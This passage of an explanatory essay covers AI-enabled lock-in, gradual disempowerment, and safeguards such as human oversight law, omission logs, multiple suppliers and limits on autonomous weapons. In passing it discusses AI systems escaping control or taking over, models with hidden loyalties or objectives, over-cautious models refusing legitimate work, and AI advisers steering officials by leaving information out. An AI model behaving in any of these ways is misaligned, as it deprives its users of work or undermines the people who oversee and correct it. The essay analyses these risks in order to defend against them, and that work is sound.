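Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case that a political order could become permanent. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that an institution with such AI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They focus on whether this would be feasible and only briefly discuss whether anyone would do it.

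The institution would first have to preserve its goals without error. Digital copies make this easy. Suppose a government keeps several copies of its founding instructions, each copy has a 1 per cent chance of damage in a year, and the government repairs damaged copies every year by following the majority. With three copies, the chance that most are damaged in the same year is

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

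or about once in 3,400 years. With five copies it is about once in 100,000 years, and with nine, once in 80 million. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. One earthquake could destroy every copy in a building, so the government would spread them around the world. A deliberate attack on all of them would remain possible.

The AI systems would then have to keep following those goals. This is harder, because a system that learns from experience may change in unintended ways. Finnveden and colleagues propose restarting an unaltered version of the original system for important decisions, resetting other systems often, and having many copies vote. A very cautious institution could also ban new technology, or even new philosophical arguments, to avoid situations its founders had not foreseen. They are less certain of this part of their case than of the part about storage. But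 they expect that if people never learn to make AI follow the intended goals, misaligned AI could end up in charge, which would not restore human control either.

Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues therefore assume an institution that already dominates the world economically and militarily, or that most of the major powers have agreed to create. That is a large assumption, and competition between countries could keep it from coming true. But rulers could reach lasting stability in stages. A government might first seek only enough stability to survive the next few decades of rapid change, then find that extending it took little more effort.

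A small yearly risk of lock-in also adds up over time. If a society has a 1 per cent chance each year of entering an arrangement it can never leave, it has a 95 per cent chance of doing so within 300 years. This assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, but a society that saw the danger could reduce it.

Finnveden and colleagues say lock-in happens when the range of likely long-term futures becomes much narrower, even if people still have realistic means of change. By that definition, a free society that had thought carefully about its values and was unlikely to abandon them could be locked in. They think some stability could be good, for example if it protected basic rights but left voters free to change everything else.

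If power passed to no one, competition could keep people shut out of government, because any country that put them back in charge would risk falling behind. They could remain shut out even though no founder had fixed the system's goals, and even if competition kept changing its technology and institutions. Reversing this would require many rivals to act together, whereas rule by a few might be reversed if those few changed their minds or fell out.

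### Whether people would notice and resist

Critics think all of this underestimates how people would react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this objection to Kulveit and colleagues and to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects many smaller AI harms to build up until society collapses. He argues that both accounts include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. In his view, they treat people as onlookers who offer no serious opposition as society slides towards disaster.

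Jedlička cites historical examples of workers opposing automation. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He adds that many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

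He also expects predictions about AI to change what happens. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A prediction can also prevent an outcome, if people who expect to lose control of AI act early enough to keep it. Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very powerful AI become strong enough to redirect its development, which could happen before such AI exists.

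But resistance can fail. The British government sent troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and factory owners kept their machines. Workers won much more later in the century, when employers needed them in the factories. Kulveit and colleagues assume that police with advanced AI could contain an uprising. Jedlička thinks they should have examined this assumption more closely, but he accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that decades of gradual change could pass before unrest broke out. By then the army and police might no longer need people.

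Some people might also take the machines' side. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs or relationships depend on AI, opposed by a resistance movement of people who have lost work or freedom. He cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak.

His point about differences between countries may matter most to whether people could take power back. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so they will probably adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways. A country that kept its human officials could show others how to bring theirs back. But if automated states were much richer or stronger, slower countries would face pressure to copy them.

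Jedlička concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and he offers no way to predict which. His criticism is strongest against the claim that gradual disempowerment is the default. He gives reasons to think that *r* in the earlier formula is smaller than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but he does not say how much smaller.

80,000 Hours lists several ways power might also stay spread out without dramatic resistance. AI might improve less than expected, or no developer might gain a lasting lead. Competition could give ordinary people access to excellent AI advice, and existing regulators might be adequate. Someone planning to seize power might also hesitate to use AI systems that could turn on him.

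Hadshar replies that events could move so fast that journalists and judges would need AI to decide what deserved their attention, and that those systems might favour the companies that built them. She grants that if the bias were bad enough, people might stop using the systems, which would be safer. She worries more about bias too slight to make them stop.

### What the authors think the odds are

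Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. He uses "doom" to mean that almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if people are still alive in some form. The figure covers more than gradual disempowerment. He thinks it most likely that people will lose some influence gradually, and that AI systems will then escape control or take over more quickly.

His estimate also depends heavily on his values. Most of it comes from futures in which competition replaces people with beings that he thinks would care only about growth. He says his figure would fall to 5 or 10 per cent if he considered such a world good. He gives roughly the same chance to a single stable power that gets most values wrong, so he considers permanent rule by a few much less likely than people being replaced through competition.

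Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give odds only for whether extreme stability is possible. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no alien civilisation. 80,000 Hours gives no figure for extreme concentration of power, which it calls likely enough to be very concerning but "far from guaranteed". These are all personal judgements about a kind of state that has never existed, so no past cases can show whether they are too high or too low.

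## What could keep people in control, and what each safeguard costs

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. There are partial safeguards, however. Taxes and dividends could make up for some of what people lose as workers and taxpayers. Other measures would make sure that people, or rival machines, can still refuse, check or expose what a government does. A few of these are already law, mostly in Europe.

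### Decisions that only a person may take

A legislature can require a human official to make certain decisions, such as whether to stop a family's benefits. The official can then notice an error, listen to the claimant or refuse an order. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest law in this area, but it mostly requires people to oversee AI systems and rarely forbids those systems to make decisions. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those that assess benefit claims or asylum applications and those that help judges research the law. The rules do not cover systems that brief ministers or draft bills, so the Act does little to stop leaders from signing documents they have not checked.

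The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the systems. The Commission's *Article 26* requires agencies and companies that use these systems to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, and to support them. They must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them.

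Neither article limits how many cases one overseer may handle or sets how long a check should take. An agency that gave one official 5,000 decisions a day to check would arguably fail to support that official, but a regulator or court would have to establish this.

The strictest check applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The police might therefore act on a mistaken match to a protester without a second person checking it.

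These rules do not apply yet. They were due to cover most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. They also now require employers only to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than to ensure it.

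Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, so a parliament can let an agency automate such decisions as long as the law includes safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so adding a human signature at the end may not be enough to avoid the rule.

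This protection may weaken. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Britain has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most automated decisions if people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

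### Whether the person checks anything

Human oversight has often become routine approval. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process.

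In a 2022 article, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. He also argued that the policies can make a flawed system look safe and shift the blame to frontline staff.

Oversight worked better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault gave some families the wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. It probably helped that they had talked to the caller and could look up the family's records, since a reviewer who sees only the machine's summary has nothing to compare it with.

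*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how a regulator could tell whether an organisation meets these requirements. A checklist can confirm that overseers have been trained, but not that they find mistakes. Auditors could test that by planting errors. If overseers catch 30 of 200 planted errors, they are probably missing about 85 per cent of real errors of the same difficulty.

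Checking automated decisions properly takes a lot of staff. An agency that makes a million decisions a year and spends 15 minutes checking each one needs 250,000 hours, or about 156 full-time reviewers. Checking a random 5 per cent would take eight people and would show how often the system errs, but no human would review most claimants' cases.

Niu proposes making officials wait before they approve a high-stakes decision, and requiring them to ask for more evidence or write down their reasons. Private companies have little incentive to slow themselves down, so Niu expects such requirements to come mainly from regulation and the terms on which governments buy AI. A finance minister could undo these safeguards without repealing any rules by not replacing reviewers who leave.

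### Records of what an adviser left out

An AI adviser can steer a minister by leaving information out. Niu proposes a "right to audit negative provenance", which would require the system to keep a record of the material it did not use. The record would separate documents the model read, documents the search found but ranked too low, and passages the system cut for length. The system would give a standard reason for each exclusion, such as age or repetition. In the earlier fuel tax example, the record would include the letter about bus drivers that ranked eleventh.

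Lists of the documents a system left out could give only the date, subject and score of confidential ones. A minister would rarely read these lists, but an auditor could compare thousands of them and find, for instance, that the system usually leaves out letters from district offices. The same method would show which records a benefits system left out of a claimant's file.

Storing logs costs little compared with auditors' time. Auditors also can't learn from the logs about evidence that nobody collected. The agency being audited usually controls the logs, so it could delete them or stop collecting them unless the law gave an outside body its own copy. The AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but a citizen may take longer than that to discover a mistake.

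One of Niu's two further proposals is to attach a counter-argument to every important draft and record why the official accepted or rejected it. This would give the minister more options, but if the same model writes both the draft and the counter-argument, both may leave out the same considerations.

The other is to let a separate safety team block a system's release, and to judge the team's independence by whether it has ever done so. Niu illustrates why outsiders matter with a widely used American health algorithm that treated patients' past costs as a measure of their medical need. The algorithm gave sicker Black patients too low a priority, and the problem stayed largely hidden until outside researchers, led by Ziad Obermeyer, examined the algorithm in 2019.

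### AI that puts the law above its operator

A ruler whose AI workforce is loyal only to him or her does not need officials or officers to agree. To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to follow the law even when their operator orders them to break it. If someone asked a system to help with a coup, it would refuse and alert independent bodies. Developers would write these rules into their published descriptions of how a model should behave and into their contracts with governments.

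The law is often unclear, and each way of settling doubtful cases gives somebody power. If the AI follows what the writers of its rules intended, they can claim intentions that nobody else could have read in the text. If it defers to a committee or a court, that body could stage a coup by interpreting the law to suit itself. People would ignore a supreme court that awarded itself the powers of parliament, but a fully deferential machine would obey it. If the AI interprets the text alone, someone may find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues have no complete solution, and recommend testing systems on as many strange and disputed cases as possible before anyone relies on them.

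Some dangerous acts, such as building a hidden loyalty into a model, may also be legal, so the rules would have to forbid them separately. Auditors would then need to look inside the model. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Companies may resist giving outsiders that much access because it exposes trade secrets.

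Over-cautious models would refuse legitimate work, giving their users a reason to want the rules removed. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract terms on its own, but it can drop the supplier, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. A ruler who controls the legislature can have the law changed, and the machines would then enforce the new law faithfully.

Some of these measures shift power without reducing it. Rose Hadshar told Qureshi that audits for hidden loyalties make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but could also remove the company's means of disabling its systems if a government abused them. Government oversight of AI companies also restrains the companies, but it strengthens the officials who supervise them.

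Davidson and colleagues suggest that regulation could require companies to seek approval before certain dangerous advanced AI projects or releases. But an official with the power to refuse approval could also block a safe model because its maker had criticised the government, unless a court or the legislature could overturn the refusal.

### Several independent suppliers

If one company supplies all of an army's AI, a hidden loyalty or a successful hack could give one person control of the whole force. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy critical systems from several companies whose products can also monitor one another.

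If each supplier independently has a 5 per cent chance of hiding a loyalty in its systems, and three suppliers each provide a third of the force, the chance that all three have done so is 1 in 8,000. The chance that at least one has is 14 per cent. Using three suppliers instead of one therefore makes a takeover of the whole force much less likely, but a takeover of part of it more likely. This protects a country only if a third of the force cannot win on its own, and coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

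The suppliers must also be independent in practice. If all three build their products on the same company's model, the chance of a single hidden loyalty across the whole force goes back to 5 per cent. A government must pay for separate testing, training and maintenance, and get the systems to work together in battle. Small countries may not be able to afford this. Procurement officials could abandon the policy to save money, and a merger between suppliers could end it without a government decision. A single national AI project would also end it, so Davidson and colleagues oppose one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

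### Limits on how much force one person may command

Davidson and colleagues suggest two ways to stop one person from commanding enough machines for a coup. One is to have each junior officer control a small group of weapons, so that a general would still have to persuade many people. If 100 officers controlled 100 drones each, a plotter who needed 2,000 drones would have to recruit 20 officers, which would be difficult unless the plotter also appointed them.

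Under the second, large groups of weapons would act together, but only after several people approved the order, and a court might be able to veto it. If any five of seven officials had to agree, a plotter would need to win over five, but an enemy could stop the army from acting by killing or cutting off three. Nuclear forces already use a version of this rule. Two American officers must act together to launch a missile, but the president alone can give the order.

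More speculatively, Davidson and colleagues propose that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers would deal with an uprising, so they could still refuse orders. The government would have to keep enough soldiers for this, and a ruler might evade the rule by claiming that the protesters were foreign fighters. A remote off-switch that did not depend on the AI's judgement would add protection, but whoever held it could disarm the country.

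Current rules on autonomous weapons do not limit how many one person may command. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, but the directive does not ban them, and the Pentagon can change it. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, according to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law.

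The UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold further talks on autonomous weapons. Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war. But Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the main negotiations, held under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, require consensus, so one government can block them. The convention also does not apply to riots, so a treaty under it could protect soldiers and civilians in war but leave police free to use the same weapons against crowds at home.

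### Equal access to strong AI

A president whose AI advisers are far better than anyone else's can out-argue the legislature, find loopholes before the courts do and overwhelm journalists with material. Davidson and colleagues want legislators from all major parties, company employees and outside auditors to have the same access to AI systems as the head of state and AI company leaders. Journalists and academics could also get access. Hadshar also favours giving several branches of government the best systems.

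How widely AI should be shared depends on what it can do. Davidson and colleagues would make political strategy and analysis widely available, because these carry little risk of catastrophe. They would give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems, and keep weapons design secret but supervised by several government bodies. Wider access gives spies and criminals more chances to steal or misuse a system.

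A legislature that can run 100 copies of a model will struggle to check a ministry that runs 100,000 of the same model. The legislature therefore needs a computing budget that the executive cannot cut. But legislators do not always protect their own expertise. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, saving roughly $20 million a year, and lost a staff of specialists who had advised both parties.

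### AI delegates that act for citizens

People who no longer have a human official to persuade could have an AI argue for them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests accurately and can keep up with the systems replacing people. A delegate could read a draft regulation overnight, warn a bus driver that it would end her route, file an objection, and appeal if the ministry ignored it. Many people who cannot afford a lawyer would gain an effective way to object to government decisions.

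Governments might listen less to public comments if every citizen had an AI delegate to file them. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. If every delegate objected to every rule, officials would need AI to summarise the objections, and the summary could leave out some people's objections. Agencies could require proof that a real person stood behind each comment, but this would make anonymous criticism harder.

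The company that runs the delegates could also bias them, cut them off or copy what people tell them in confidence. Richer people could buy better ones. Hadshar adds that tools that help people coordinate would help plotters too. The biggest problem is that delegates strengthen explicit influence without restoring implicit influence, because a government that can safely ignore its citizens can ignore their delegates as well.

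Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that making it easier for people to influence the state would be enough. A direct democracy, for example, might respond faster to voters whose opinions AI had already shaped.

### Measuring human influence

Without measurements, people may notice a loss of influence only when they try to use it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income separately from labour and capital, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of laws, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security, and how much democratic procedures still affect outcomes. Agencies' own logs, audits and strikes would also provide useful figures.

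| Measure | Source | Could governments collect it now? |
|---|---|---|
| How often officials change an AI recommendation | Agency logs | Yes |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Tests by auditors | Yes |
| Length and cross-references of new laws | Published statutes | Yes |
| How often public objections change a draft rule | Drafts and final texts | Yes, with some judgement |
| Normal service that continues during a strike | Ports, hospitals and power companies | Yes, when strikes occur |
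| Money that AI agents spend without human approval | Banks and payment companies | Only if they label such payments |
| Share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes | Company surveys | Not reliably |
| AI's share of national income | National accounts | Not without a new category |

No single figure can show whether officials are still reviewing recommendations properly. If officials change fewer recommendations each year, the system may have improved or the officials may have stopped reading. Planting errors and checking whether officials catch them can help show which has happened. Measures also become less useful once they are targets, because a manager who must show a 5 per cent override rate can tell staff to make trivial edits.

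Governments would need to start measuring people's influence before automation is complete, so that they have a baseline for later comparison. Even with a baseline, Kulveit and colleagues consider it an open question how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence, and at what point the loss of influence becomes critical.

### Costs, evasion and agreement between states

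Almost every safeguard gives up some speed or money. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a rule sacrifices, the more reason people have to get around it. For example, a company could keep a human director who approves whatever the AI proposes, and an army could call its weapons supervised because one officer watches 10,000 of them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps.

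Countries face the same incentive. If some states give up economic gains to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies could be those whose citizens have the least. This risk is greater if a safeguard slows growth than if it takes a fixed share of output. Suppose two equal economies would grow by 4 per cent a year, but one adopts rules that reduce its growth to 3 per cent. After 30 years, it is a quarter smaller than the other. If the rules instead cost 1 per cent of output without slowing growth, it stays 1 per cent smaller.

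Logs, audits and human hearings for benefit claims would probably put a country at little disadvantage in most cases, so it could adopt them without waiting for its rivals. Restrictions on using AI in research or industry could slow a country's growth for decades, and limits on military AI could cause it to lose a war, so these safeguards most need agreement between states.

Such agreements are easiest when neither side would gain much by cheating. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, but the statement included no inspections. Autonomous weapons are harder to control, because a software update could turn a supervised drone into one that chooses its own targets. Countries can also abandon a treaty when a threat grows. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania,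 Finland and Poland moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the danger from Russia.

Davidson and colleagues see two reasons to expect some safeguards to survive. Many people who might seize power would do so only if given an easy opportunity, so even a removable barrier could prevent most attempts. Also, as long as nobody knows who will control the strongest AI, even powerful leaders have an interest in preventing a rival from using it against them. That interest weakens once one of them is clearly ahead.
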